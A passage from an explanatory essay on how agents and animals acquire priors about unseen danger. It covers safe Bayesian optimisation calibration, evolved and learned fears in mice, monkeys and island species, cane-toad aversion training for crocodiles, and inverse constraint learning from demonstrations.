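A set of stated probabilities is *calibrated* if events given a probability of 1% happen about 1% of the time, and so on for other values. The SafeOpt experiments can be checked for calibration because the experimenters knew the true curves. With *B* = 2.5, events given a probability of 1% happened 13% of the time on the worst curve. The β = 2 shortcut produces a band that should contain the true value about 95% of the time at any single point. Fiedler and colleagues found that the curve left the band somewhere in about 27% of data sets on average, though this rate varied hugely between curves. The estimates of Tokmak and colleagues erred in the other direction, since the method allowed 10% of them to be too low and only 1% were.

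People can learn to estimate probabilities better if they quickly find out how their forecasts turned out, as weather forecasters do every day. Someone who estimates the chance of a rare catastrophe gets almost no such feedback. If the true risk is 1% per trial, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing no accident in 300 trials. An engineer would therefore need about 300 accident-free trials to be reasonably confident that the risk is below 1%, and about 3 million to be as confident that it is below one in a million, even though any of those trials could cause the accident.

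Experts are more reliable when they report what has already worked. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) deals with tuning mobile-phone antennas, where engineers can take safe starting settings from current deployments. Engineers don't have to specify any probabilities, but this approach covers only conditions like those in which the antennas have already run.

Engineers also seem to write down few beliefs beyond this. The 2026 review of Bayesian optimisation covers 110 papers with hardware applications, and only three report a starting prediction other than a constant. The review attributes this to engineers usually having no further knowledge to put in.

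### What the designer left out

Every hand-written prior needs a rule for cases the designer didn't consider. In the bridge experiment, the agent's calculation starts by giving a risk of 1 to every square it has observed to be unsafe and 0 to every other square. If the designer forgot to mark a hazard as unsafe, the agent treats it as safe. Learned shields can have the same default. The optimistic version in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* treats almost all actions as safe from the start.

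SafeOpt has the opposite default and forbids every setting it hasn't shown to be safe. In the two-lever example, an agent that knows only that A is safe, and has no reason to think B is similar, would pull A forever. It would do the same if a lever C appeared, even if C were harmless and paid 1 a round. An agent whose list mentions only B would be allowed to pull C on the first day.

Forbidding the unknown protects an agent only from dangers that show up in what the designer chose to measure. In the antenna example, one safety condition is that a large enough share of users gets a good signal. A setting could meet that condition while overheating the equipment. If the safety conditions omitted temperature, the algorithm would certify the setting as safe without warning the engineers that a condition was missing.

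Designers can add a danger missing from their prior once someone has seen it. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026), users can mark any robot trial as a crash, and the algorithm then ranks that setting below all those that didn't crash. In tests on artificial functions, this cut the number of crashes by 63%. The paper's definition of a crash excludes anything that leaves the system unrecoverable, so the method needs at least one accident that the robot can survive, which a trap doesn't allow.

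## How evolution builds fears into animals

A population of animals can, in a sense, learn from fatal accidents, whereas a designer with one robot cannot learn from an accident that destroys it. Animals that die young leave no offspring, and over many generations this changes the reactions to danger that animals are born with. Natural selection therefore supplies a prior about danger that is based on past deaths.

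### Selection has the form of Bayes' rule

Biologists describe selection among inherited variants with the *replicator equation*. In its simplest form, where all survivors have equally many offspring, it reads:

share of a variant in the next generation = its present share × its survival rate ÷ the population's average survival rate

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matched the equation to Bayes' rule term by term:

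| Bayes' rule | Selection |
|---|---|
| Prior weight of a hypothesis | Present share of a variant |
| Probability the hypothesis gave to what happened | The variant's survival rate |
| Weighted average of that probability over all hypotheses | Average survival rate |
| Posterior weight | Share in the next generation |

Suppose 1% of the mice in a field run for cover when a shadow grows overhead. Of these mice, 95% live long enough to breed, compared with 90% of the others. The average survival rate is then 0.9005, so the runners' share after one generation is 0.01 × 0.95 ÷ 0.9005, or about 1.055%. This small change compounds because every generation multiplies the runners' odds by 0.95/0.90. They make up half the population after 85 generations, about 69% after 100 and 99.8% after 200.

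No individual mouse learns anything during this process. If 10,000 mice are born in each generation, about 89,000 mice in the first 100 generations die before breeding.

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the match with Bayes' rule. *Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference* (2025) argues that a population as a whole really performs Bayesian inference. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, thought the analogy provided "little more than a match of labels". Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, found the same match independently of Harper but put it the other way round, with Bayesian updating as a simple case of the replicator equation. It is simpler because the probability that a hypothesis gives to an observation doesn't depend on the weights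 of its rivals, whereas a variant's survival rate can depend on how common the other variants are. For example, hiding in burrows works well until too many mice want the same burrows.

Iacovacci (2026) points out in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* that the match holds only for pure selection in an infinitely large population. In a real population, luck also matters. By a standard approximation in population genetics, the chance that a new variant lasts is about twice its relative advantage. A single mouse born with the running reaction has an advantage of 0.95/0.90 − 1, or 5.6%, so the reaction would die out about nine times in ten despite its usefulness.

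Mutation breaks the match between evolution and Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis above zero if it starts there, but a mutation can add a new variant to the population. Iacovacci therefore prefers to describe evolution as a long series of experiments, in which each mutant offspring is the treated subject and its parent is the control. Unlike the agents in the earlier sections, evolution can add hypotheses it was missing, but this takes many generations and a mutation that happens to help.

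### Survival counts, accuracy doesn't

Selection favours whatever keeps animals alive and breeding, whether or not it is a correct belief. Suppose one rustle in a hundred is a predator, and a mouse that ignores a predator dies half the time. Ignoring a rustle then carries a 0.5% risk of death. If a mouse that runs away loses some food and adds a 0.1% risk of death, mice that run from every rustle will take over the population, even though 99 of every 100 escapes are unnecessary.

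The mouse's genes only have to build a nervous system that makes it run when it hears a rustle, without storing the 1% or the 50%. Selection acts on the behaviour, so it tends to produce something like a safe prior without calibrated probabilities. But if running raised the risk of death by more than 0.5%, selection would favour mice that ignored rustles.

### Innate reactions to cues

The simplest kind of inherited fear is a reaction to a particular sight or smell the first time an animal encounters it. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, tested this by showing laboratory mice a dark disc that expanded quickly on a screen, like the outline of a diving hawk. The mice ran or froze, though they had never seen a hawk. According to a review, *The neural circuits of innate fear*, the reaction can begin within about a quarter of a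 second, which suggests that it involves very little processing in the brain.

The reaction also depends on where the disc appears. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse* (2023), mice fled to a refuge in 42 of 56 trials (75%) when the disc expanded overhead, typically after about half a second. When it expanded on a screen to one side, they fled in 36 of 68 trials (53%), after about 1.8 seconds. The difference makes sense because birds of prey come from above.

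An innate fear need not be present from birth. *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* describes tests on mice of different ages. At 16 days old, a few days after their eyes had opened, 11 of 12 did not flee from the disc. Some froze, so they had apparently noticed it. They also moved unusually slowly in general, which may be why they didn't run for cover.

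Ferrero, Lemon and colleagues (2011), in *Detection and avoidance of a carnivore odor by prey*, traced the reaction to carnivore smells to a single chemical, 2-phenylethylamine. They found that it activates a smell receptor in mice that responded to bobcat and mountain lion urine but not to the urine of mice, rats or humans. They then measured the chemical in 123 urine samples from 38 species of mammal and found levels above 2 micromoles per litre in 18 of the 19 carnivores and in none of the 19 other species.

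To test behaviour, they put 12 rats, one at a time, in a square arena for ten minutes each, with a smell in one corner. A rat with no preference would spend about a quarter of its time in the quarter of the arena around that corner.

| Smell in the corner | Time spent in that quarter |
|---|---|
| Water | 26.7% |
| Benzylamine (a closely related chemical) | 29% |
| 2-phenylethylamine | 8.0% |
| Lion urine | 5.2% |
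| Coyote urine | 4.6% |

Finally, Ferrero and colleagues used an enzyme to break down the 2-phenylethylamine in diluted lion urine, and the rats no longer showed significant avoidance. When they put the chemical back, the rats avoided the urine as much as before. So the chemical was necessary for the full reaction to lion urine, and it could also produce avoidance by itself.

A cue can be as simple as a single chemical. Rosen, Asok and Chakraborty (2015), in *The smell of fear*, report that TMT, a chemical in fox droppings, makes rats and mice freeze even if they have never encountered it. The paper treats TMT as a threat signal that need not be painful. But *Large-scale forward genetics screening identifies Trpa1 as a chemosensor* describes mice without a working copy of the gene Trpa1, which makes a receptor for pungent and irritating substances. These mice reacted much less to TMT, although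 they could apparently still smell a closely related chemical and learn to fear it. At least part of the apparent fear of foxes therefore seems to depend on a receptor for irritants.

### Prepared learning

An animal may also inherit a tendency to learn some dangers more easily than others. John Garcia and Robert Koelling published the classic experiment on this in 1966. Their rats drank flavoured water from a spout, and each lick set off a light and a clicking noise. Garcia and Koelling then made some rats ill and gave others electric shocks. They later tested the flavour separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavoured water but kept drinking the bright, noisy water, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

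Both groups had encountered both cues, so neither cue was too faint to notice. The rats linked different cues to different kinds of harm. A rat behaves as if it started with a strong belief that tastes can cause illness and a very weak belief that lights can. Garcia and Koelling's rats seem to have inherited the kind of belief that connected the warning lamp to the trap in the two-lever example.

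Rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory generally aren't afraid of snakes, but they can learn the fear by watching other monkeys. Around 1990, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka edited videotapes so that the same frightened monkey appeared to be reacting either to a snake or to artificial flowers. Monkeys that watched the snake version became afraid of snakes, but those that watched the flower version didn't become afraid of flowers.

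The advantage of snakes over flowers seems to be specific to fear. When Cook and Mineka used the same snake and flower images as signals in a task with a food reward, monkeys learned equally fast with both, so flowers are probably not just harder for them to tell apart or remember.

This arrangement lets a species that inherits a few suspicions adjust to local conditions. A monkey that lives where there are no snakes doesn't spend time avoiding them. But an animal can learn a fear only if another animal is already afraid or if it survives a bad experience.

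### Aversion after one trial

Most learning in animals takes repeated trials, and the consequence has to follow the cue within seconds. But taste aversion can form after one trial, even when the illness comes hours later. In a 1967 experiment by James Smith and David Roll, rats drank a sweet solution once and then received a dose of X-rays, which makes them ill. Rats irradiated up to 12 hours after drinking still avoided the sweet taste afterwards.

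Bayes' rule shows how a single experience can be enough to teach an animal to avoid something. Suppose a rat begins with a 20% suspicion that any unfamiliar food is poisonous. Poison makes it ill 90% of the time, and it falls ill for other reasons 2% of the time. If it eats something new and falls ill, its suspicion of that food rises to about 92%. Now suppose it has only a 0.1% suspicion that a flashing light can make it ill. If it falls ill after seeing the light, that suspicion rises to about 4%, so the rat carries on as before. The numbers are invented and the rat does not do this arithmetic, but the example shows why a strong prior belief makes fast learning possible.

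Fast learning can also create an aversion to the wrong food. In a 1978 study by the psychologist Ilene Bernstein, children ate an unusual flavour of ice cream shortly before chemotherapy that causes nausea. They were later much less likely to choose that ice cream than children who had not had the ice cream and the drugs together, even though the drugs had caused the nausea.

One-trial learning protects an animal only if the first trial isn't fatal. Rats improve their chances by eating just a little of any unfamiliar food, which lets them survive many poisons and learn to avoid them. If even a tiny dose is fatal, only an innate aversion to the poison's taste or smell would help.

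### The dispute over human fears

In 1971, the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that humans, too, are prepared to fear certain things. He observed that most phobias concern objects and events that mattered to the survival of the species. His preparedness theory predicts that people learn fears of ancestral threats faster than other fears and lose them more slowly. Arne Öhman and Susan Mineka later developed the theory by proposing a *fear module*, a specialised brain system that these threats activate quickly and automatically.

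Landová, Peléšková and colleagues (2020) summarise the main evidence in *Venomous snakes elicit stronger fear than nonvenomous ones*. In a typical experiment, people look at pictures of either snakes and spiders or flowers and mushrooms, and an electric shock follows some of the pictures. The experimenters measure fear by how much the skin sweats. Several studies found that the difference in sweating between pictures followed by a shock and pictures that weren't was larger for snakes and spiders than for flowers and mushrooms. For snakes and spiders, this difference persisted even when the experimenters said there would be no more shocks, or showed each picture for only about 30 milliseconds before covering it with another.

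Landová and colleagues also compared people's reactions to ten species of venomous viper and ten harmless burrowing snakes. The vipers produced a stronger skin response. However, the participants were 28 years old on average and could have learned from films what a dangerous snake looks like, so the result can't separate an inherited fear from a learned one.

Coelho, Suttiwan and colleagues (2019), in *Are Humans Prepared to Detect, Fear, and Avoid Snakes?*, compared the laboratory findings with how snakes bite. Snakes usually strike from less than about 60 centimetres away, often in under a tenth of a second. People take about 400 milliseconds to press a key on seeing a picture of a snake, so detecting a snake quickly would be useless once it was within reach. People would have to detect it from at least a step away. But snakes are so well camouflaged that observers with more than 20 years'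 experience missed over three-quarters of the snakes around them in flat, lightly vegetated country.

This doesn't refute preparedness. Coelho and colleagues themselves note that snakes may be well hidden because primates became good at spotting them, and nobody has counted the bites that people avoided by seeing the snake in time. Their criticism of the comparison pictures is harder to answer. People notice animals in general faster than plants or objects, so an experiment that compares snakes with mushrooms may be measuring a reaction to animals. Evolution also can't have prepared people for modern threats such as guns, yet in a visual search task pictures of these threats caught people's attention faster than pictures of snakes did.

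Coelho and colleagues suggest reconsidering an older idea, the *selective habituation hypothesis*, which holds that prey animals start with a broad image of a predator and gradually stop reacting to whatever proves harmless. This fits some observations of monkeys. Young white-faced capuchins give alarm calls at many harmless animals, and only later tell snake species apart. Campbell's monkeys in the Taï forest of West Africa called at Gaboon vipers, which live there, but not at black mambas, which don't. On this account, animals inherit a broad, vague prior and learn most of the detail from experience.

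*Understanding animal fears* (Armfield, 2007) proposes a rival explanation that needs no inherited list of threats: people fear an animal to the extent that they see it as dangerous, disgusting, unpredictable and beyond their control. Armfield asked 162 students to rate four commonly feared animals (spiders, snakes, rats and cockroaches) and four that few people fear. These perceptions accounted for a further 20% to 51% of the variation in fear, depending on the animal, beyond the effect of how fast the students imagined it moving towards them. The students' own bad experiences with an animal were unrelated to their fear of it. However, a link between fear and perceived danger is unsurprising, and the study does not establish where the perceptions come from, so they could be partly inherited.

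Spider fear is especially hard to explain by preparedness, because few spider species have ever been a serious danger to people. One suggestion is that it is an overextended fear of scorpions. Landová, Štolhoferová and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Attentional, emotional, and behavioral response toward spiders, scorpions, crabs, and snakes* by timing people's answers in a search task with animal pictures in the middle. The more people feared spiders, the more the spider and crab pictures slowed them down, but scorpion pictures had no significant effect of this kind. This counts against the suggestion and leaves spider fear without an agreed evolutionary explanation.

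Cecilia Heyes, Nick Chater and Dominic Dwyer take a position between the two sides. In a paper summarised by Sotala (2020) in *Attention to snakes not fear of snakes*, they argue that humans inherited a tendency to look at things shaped like snakes and spiders. If people pay more attention to snakes, they have more opportunities to connect them with something bad, so they learn to fear them faster even if the fear system itself has no bias towards snakes. The results of Cook and Mineka's food task are hard to explain with the simplest version of this account, at least for monkeys, because extra attention should have made the snake images better signals for food as well.

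### Cues and concepts

The attention account raises a more general question about what genes can encode. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2025) approaches it by dividing the brain into two parts. The hypothalamus and brainstem are mostly hardwired and generate innate reactions, while the cortex and some other regions learn a model of the world from scratch. Genes can specify how the eyes and nose connect to the hardwired part, so they can build a detector for expanding shadows. But they cannot specify which neurons will represent a particular learned concept, because each brain forms its own concepts during its lifetime.

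Some AI safety researchers apply this reasoning to death. A person's concept of death is learned and probably has no fixed location in the brain. People who are blind from birth develop substantially different functional areas from sighted people, so a circuit tied to one fixed place would miss a given concept in some brains. On this view, genes can make an animal afraid of heights or loud noises but can't directly make it afraid of dying.

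Byrnes thinks that evolution found indirect ways round the problem. His sketch of how small children come to fear strangers shows the idea:

1. A hardwired detector signals that an adult is close by. The default reaction is fear.
2. A learned part of the brain, whose job is to predict the hardwired reactions, had expected nothing in particular. It adjusts and now predicts fear when it sees this person.
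3. The stranger stays, plays and does no harm. The fear fades, and the prediction changes again.
4. At the next meeting, the learned part predicts safety. The hardwired circuit goes along with this prediction, and the child stays calm.

The child ends up with a specific attitude to a face, although no gene describes that face. Byrnes presents this as an exercise in how such a mechanism could work, and isn't sure that it happens in humans. An essay in the magazine Asterisk says the details of his wider theory are far from validated, but cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain as supporting evidence. The study found that a disproportionate number of the brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes thinks evolution put most of its specific instructions.

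Evolutionary psychologists reply more directly that selection can reduce deaths without any concept of death. Jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators from behind, and many prey animals have eyes on the sides of their heads, so they can see almost all around. These bodies protect animals from death as effectively as a fear would. LeDoux (2021), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, similarly argues that behaviour which keeps organisms alive is far older than consciousness. Genes also build hands and immune systems in ways nobody fully understands, so it would be rash to rule out a complex inherited fear because nobody can say how genes would produce it.

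Even those who doubt that genes can point to the concept of death accept that selection makes animals better at avoiding death. The two sides disagree about what the genes put into the brain to achieve this. A third view is that the old circuits for pain, hunger and breathlessness link the genes to the concept, because the learned part of the brain has to predict the circuits' activity. The thought of a man with a knife can make the heart race, for example, so an inherited reaction can become attached to a learned concept.

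The disagreement matters most for a danger that gives no warning an animal can sense. Suppose a river has a deadly undercurrent that leaves no sign on the surface. Genes that work only through cues could at most make animals avoid all rivers of that kind, and the animals would then lose the water and food there. An adult who hears about the undercurrent will stay out of that one river because the word "drown" already frightens them, but a toddler may walk in.

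## What evolved fears do when the danger is new

The river was an invented case, but real animals have met many new dangers in the last few centuries because people have carried predators and poisonous species to places that had none. Biologists have closely studied two such cases, one of island animals that had lost their fear of predators and one of Australian predators that met a poisonous toad.

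### How fear fades on islands

Charles Darwin noticed that animals on remote islands often let people walk right up to them. He thought they had lost their escape behaviour because predators were rare or absent. Biologists call this *island tameness*. Cooper, Pyron and Garland's *Island tameness* (2014) tested the idea on 66 lizard species by comparing published measurements of how close a person could walk before the lizard ran. People could get closer to island species than to mainland ones, and closer still on islands far from the mainland, where predatory mammals are often absent.

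Evolved fear fades when the danger disappears. Without predators, mice that ran from every rustle would lose food and gain no safety, so selection would favour those that stayed and ate. Inherited fear is therefore less durable than the permanent suspicion of lever B in the agent that always pulls lever A.

Animals can lose an evolved fear quickly. In 2003, conservationists moved some northern quolls, small carnivorous marsupials, to an Australian island without predators. By 2016, fewer than 13 generations later, their descendants no longer reacted to the smell of dingoes, Australia's wild dogs. Jolly and Phillips (2020), in *Rapid evolution in predator-free conservation havens*, argue that the quolls had evolved and didn't just lack experience, because among quolls raised in captivity, those from the mainland still reacted to the smell and those from the island did not. Within four years,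 the island had more quolls than it could feed. Cautious quolls then spent less time foraging than bold ones and lost out to them, so selection acted against fear instead of merely ceasing to maintain it.

A single remaining predator may be enough to prevent this. *Sustained predation pressure may prevent the loss of anti‐predator traits* compares woylies, small hopping marsupials, in two fenced Australian conservation reserves. In one, which had been free of predatory mammals for 11 years, the woylies differed markedly from those outside in behaviour and build. In the other, where a native marsupial predator still lived, they mostly did not differ after seven years. Two reserves of different ages are weak evidence, but lizards in Greece show a similar pattern. Semegen, Fornberg and colleagues (2025), in *What Need for Speed?*, raced 526 lizards from 22 sites, nearly all of them islands.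 Lizards from islands with cats or stone martens ran 32% faster on average than those from islands without predators. Lizards that lived only with other predators, such as snakes and birds, ran at speeds in between.

Some island animals are more defensive than their mainland relatives. Hayes, Person and colleagues (2024), in *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness*, expected rattlesnakes on Santa Catalina Island, off California, to be tamer than those on the mainland. But when the researchers caught them, the 10 island snakes tried to bite 4.7 times as often as the 20 mainland snakes, and those that bit injected about twice as much venom after allowing for body size. The island has fewer birds of prey, but in recent centuries it has had far more cats, pigs and hoofed animals, which can trample snakes. Hayes and colleagues think these introduced mammals best explain the result. If they are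 right, the result is consistent with the usual explanation for island tameness, that animals become less defensive where they face fewer threats, because these snakes faced more.

### When predators arrive

About 95% of the bird and mammal extinctions since 1500 happened on islands, and Hayes and colleagues attribute this largely to the animals' tameness toward introduced predators and human hunters. Cats alone have caused at least 48 extinctions of island species, according to Semegen and colleagues. Experience has taught marine iguanas in the Galápagos to run from introduced predators sooner, but still too late to escape them reliably.

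The Balearic lizard disappeared from the main island of Menorca, probably after people brought in predators in ancient times, and now survives there only on the surrounding islets. Mencía, Ortega and Pérez-Mellado (2017), in *From tameness to wariness*, put 24 lizards from each of three islets into boxes that smelled of one of three snakes or of nothing. The lizards behaved the same way in every box. The Italian wall lizard, a newcomer that lives on the main island among the snakes, moved slowly and waved its tail when it smelled the only one of the three known to eat lizards.

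Old fears carry over to new predators that resemble old ones. Around Sydney, bandicoots (small marsupials) avoid gardens with dogs but not gardens with cats, although both pets arrived about 200 years ago. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* (Frank, Carthey and Banks, 2016) describes one explanation, that the bandicoots' ancestors had lived with dingoes, which are close relatives of dogs, but had never met anything like a cat. Island bandicoots, unlike those on the mainland, do not recognise dogs as a threat. So an inherited prior covers a new danger only if the danger shares cues with an old one.

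### A poison with no warning

In 1935, people released cane toads in Queensland to control pests of sugar cane. The toads have since spread across more than 1.2 million square kilometres of Australia. They carry a poison that stops the heart. Most native predators have no evolutionary history with toads and die within minutes of trying to eat one. O'Donnell (2010) reports that quoll numbers crashed soon after the toads reached Kakadu National Park and several populations there went extinct. Some populations of freshwater crocodiles fell by more than 70%.

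Crocodiles that have never met toxic toads treat them as food. For *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey* (2022), Aiyer, Shine and colleagues hung up pieces of chicken and pieces of toad with almost all the poison removed. In places the toads had not reached, crocodiles took 290 chicken baits and 262 toad baits. Where toads had lived for about eight years, they took 19 chicken baits and 5 toad baits. The crocodiles that had never met toads seemed to notice something odd, since they shook about half of the toad baits in the water, compared with 28% of the chicken. They still ate both at the same rate.

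Crocodiles that live among toads probably learned to avoid them. Newly hatched crocodiles were equally willing to eat toads whether or not toads had killed many crocodiles in the area the hatchlings came from, which is evidence against an inherited aversion.

Monitor lizards are more careful. Pettit, Ward-Fear and Shine (2020), in *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist with a toxic invader*, offered toad legs to two species across Australia. No monitor ate one where toads lived. In areas without toads, about 40% also refused, though they readily ate other food. Pettit and colleagues conclude that monitors are cautious about the new prey. But wild monitors had presumably never seen a chicken neck either, and every lace monitor that inspected one ate it, so something about the toad itself may have put them off.

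This caution protects a monitor only if it lasts. If each monitor had a 40% chance of refusing any toad it met, independently each time, its chance of refusing five in a row would be about 1%. Yellow-spotted monitors have declined by more than 90% in some places, whereas lace monitors have coped much better. The two species were equally likely to eat the first toad leg, but in other studies all the yellow-spotted monitors ate a second toad and no lace monitor did.

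Crocodiles can learn from a bad meal, as rats do, but they don't nibble at new food first. They lunge at prey and often swallow it whole, so they usually get a full dose of any poison the first time. Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024), in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, consider almost every encounter with an adult toad fatal to a crocodile of any size. Young toads contain much less poison and can make a predator ill without killing it. But they become common only after toads start breeding in an area, which can be too late for the predators that met the first arrivals.

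### Supplying a survivable sample

People can provide the first bad meal. Ward-Fear and colleagues worked with Indigenous rangers in north-western Australia as the toads were moving in. They removed the head, poison glands and internal organs from dead toads and injected the legs with lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea. They hung 2,395 baits just above the water at four sites in river gorges over five nights in a row, and left a fifth site without baits as a control. On the first and last days, they also hung up chicken necks to check whether the crocodiles were just getting full.

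The crocodiles took 92% of the toad baits on the first day and 51% on the fifth. At the most crowded isolated site, the share of toad baits taken fell from 96% to 26%, while the share of chicken baits fell only from 92% to 76%, so most of the drop for toad was not because the crocodiles were full. The table shows how many crocodiles died at Danggu, the baited site with the longest records, and at Roundwater, the control site nearby. Its percentages are shares of the estimated local population. The baiting took place in September and October 2021.

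| Year | Danggu (baited) | Roundwater (not baited) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60 (33%) | No count |
| 2020 | 63 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
| 2021 | 12, of which 3 after the baiting | 8 (40%) |
| 2022 | 21 (11%) | 8 (36%) |

At the other three baited sites, which toads had only just reached, eight crocodiles died before or during the baiting and the researchers found no more dead afterwards. These results are encouraging, but the comparison relies on one control site with about 20 crocodiles. Nine of the 12 deaths at Danggu in 2021 also came before the baiting ended, so deaths may already have been falling there. Ward-Fear and colleagues would have preferred more control sites but thought it unethical to leave more crocodiles unprotected.

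The training also wears off. When the team returned to one gorge a year later, crocodiles at first took many of the baits again, then learned to refuse them faster than before. Ward-Fear and colleagues recommend several years of baiting, partly for the young crocodiles that are most at risk.

Other predators need a different kind of sample. *Taking the bait* (Aiyer, Bell and colleagues, 2022) discusses releasing small live "teacher toads", which have worked for monitor lizards. This suits predators that investigate their prey before eating it and are small enough for a young toad to make them ill. It would not suit a large crocodile that snaps up its food. The released toads may also grow big enough to kill.

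Quolls have the longest record of training. The Territory Wildlife Park reports that some females that learned in captivity to avoid toads survived for two years in Kakadu and bred, and that some of their young reject toads. But dingoes, wild dogs and other predators killed many quolls. Cremona (2017), in *High mortality and small population size prevent population recovery*, followed a Kakadu population that did not recover after conservationists added trained quolls to it.

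The island quolls had the opposite problem. *Demographic evaluation of translocating the threatened northern quoll to two Australian islands* describes how conservationists moved 64 quolls to the islands because toads were spreading on the mainland. The move protected the quolls from toads, but their descendants lost their fear of dingoes, which Jolly and Phillips say made them ineffective for restocking the mainland. Training animals to avoid one danger, or sheltering them from it, does not prepare them for others.

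In all these programmes, somebody already knew the danger. The people who made the baits knew that toads kill crocodiles, which part of a toad is poisonous, and what dose of lithium chloride would sicken a crocodile without killing it. They knew much of this because toads had been killing predators elsewhere for decades. The crocodiles' inherited ability to learn from nausea worked well, but only after people gave them a version of the danger they could survive.

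In the two-lever example, a survivable sample would be a copy of lever B that, in a trap world, gives a reward of 0 for one round instead of forever. Someone who understands B might be able to build one, but nobody could build one for the unfamiliar lever C. The toads were new to the crocodiles, but the researchers already knew about the danger, so the baits are no evidence that this method works for a danger that is new to everyone.

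### Fears that outlast the danger

*Evolutionary mismatch* occurs when a trait suited an animal's past environment but does not suit its present one. A crocodile that eats a poisonous toad has too little fear, but mismatch can also leave an animal with too much. Kiyoko Gotanda, a zoologist at the University of Cambridge, studied small ground finches, a species of Darwin's finch, after predators introduced by people had been removed. The finches kept fleeing from harmless things for several generations, which took time away from feeding and raising their young.

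Other populations adjust faster. *Rapid ecological release of anti-predator behaviour after island-wide predator control* reports that on Floreana in the Galápagos, common cactus finches soon let people come closer, and by 2024 most responses across all the finch species were bold. The speed varies widely between animals. *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* cites one population that lost its ability to recognise predators in 130 years and another that regained it within one generation.

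Humans may show both errors. In the United States, venomous snakes kill about five people a year and road crashes kill around 40,000, but many more people have a phobia of snakes than of cars. This comparison exaggerates the error, because cars are very useful and far more common than dangerous snakes. People can also learn to notice modern threats, as the search tasks with pictures of guns showed, although noticing a threat does not necessarily mean fearing it.

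### Selection needs survivors

Selection can produce a fear of toads where some animals survive the invasion. Pettit and colleagues cite breeding experiments in which the offspring of quolls from areas with toads were less likely to eat toad flesh than the offspring of quolls from toad-free areas. Selection may also improve learning in general. Caller and Brown (2013), in *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion*, gave rainbowfish food pellets of two colours, one of them bitter. Fish from rivers where toads had lived for about 60 years ate fewer bitter pellets than fish from toad-free rivers. The fish were caught in the wild, so their own experience with tadpoles could explain part of the difference.

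A fear can spread only if some animals already have it when the danger arrives. Suppose 500 crocodiles live in a river, toads kill every crocodile that is willing to eat them, and one crocodile in 100 inherits a dislike of toads. About five survive, and they might rebuild the population. If only one crocodile in 1,000 inherits the dislike, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 has it. Jolly and Phillips describe the arrival of a new predator as a race between adaptation and extinction that often ends in extinction.

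A population that goes extinct cannot pass on a prior about the danger that killed it. The Balearic lizard died out on Menorca's main island after new predators arrived. The species survives on islets, most of which have no snakes, and the lizards there do not treat the smell of a snake as a sign of danger.

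## Human demonstrations: inferring danger from what people avoid

People can pass on knowledge of a danger much faster than natural selection can. A new worker on a building site who notices that nobody walks under the crane will probably avoid walking there too, without having seen anything fall. Some algorithms similarly learn about danger from recordings of what demonstrators do. The demonstrators supply the danger prior without having to describe or quantify the danger.

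### Learning a prohibition from a missed opportunity

The most direct method is *inverse constraint learning*, which takes the demonstrator's reward as known and infers which prohibitions the demonstrator obeys while pursuing it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) contrasts it with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the reward itself. If people know that lever B gives a reward of 1 per round but spend years pulling lever A for 0.6, inverse constraint learning infers that something about B is prohibited.

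The usual procedure has two alternating steps. It trains an agent to earn as much as possible under the current guess about what is forbidden, then changes the guess to forbid the states that this agent visits and the demonstrator doesn't. Many versions run the half-trained agent in the real environment, where it could enter a trap. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by letting the agent's mistakes happen only in a learned model:

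1. The algorithm trains a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the present state and action.
2. It takes a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration and makes 64 variants by adding random noise to the actions.
3. It predicts where each variant would lead and how much reward it would earn, including an estimate of the reward still to come after the last step.
4. It keeps the variants that would have earned more than the demonstrator did, and trains a second network to mark their states as forbidden.
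5. It also trains the second network to mark the demonstrator's own states as permitted, with the boundary close to where the demonstrator seems to have held back from a higher reward.

Zhang and colleagues prove that step 4 is sound if the demonstrator always does the best that the prohibitions allow and the predictions are exact. A variant that earns more must then break a prohibition somewhere, because otherwise the demonstrator would have chosen it.

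They tested the algorithm on simulated robots that each had a hidden rule. The demonstrators were programs that obeyed the rule, and the algorithm learned it from about 50,000 of their steps. A rival method from 2024, ICSDICE, also received 200,000 steps from policies that might break the rule. They then used each method's learned rule to train a new agent. The table shows how many of the new agent's steps broke the hidden rule per 1,000-step episode, averaged over ten runs.

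| Robot and hidden rule | ICSDICE | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged robot, limit on joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| One-legged hopper, limit on foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Running robot, forbidden area | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Two-legged walker, speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The new method did better on every robot and used less data, none of it unsafe. But even the best result averaged nearly three violations, and if the forbidden states were traps, a single violation would ruin the agent.

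The method needs both step 4 and step 5. Without step 5, the learned rule forbade everything in a test set of mixed behaviour, and the agents trained under it achieved almost nothing. Without step 4, the rule was too lax for four of the five robots. The method also relies on knowing the reward. When a network had to estimate the reward from examples, violations rose for all five robots, from 54 to 134 steps for the running robot.

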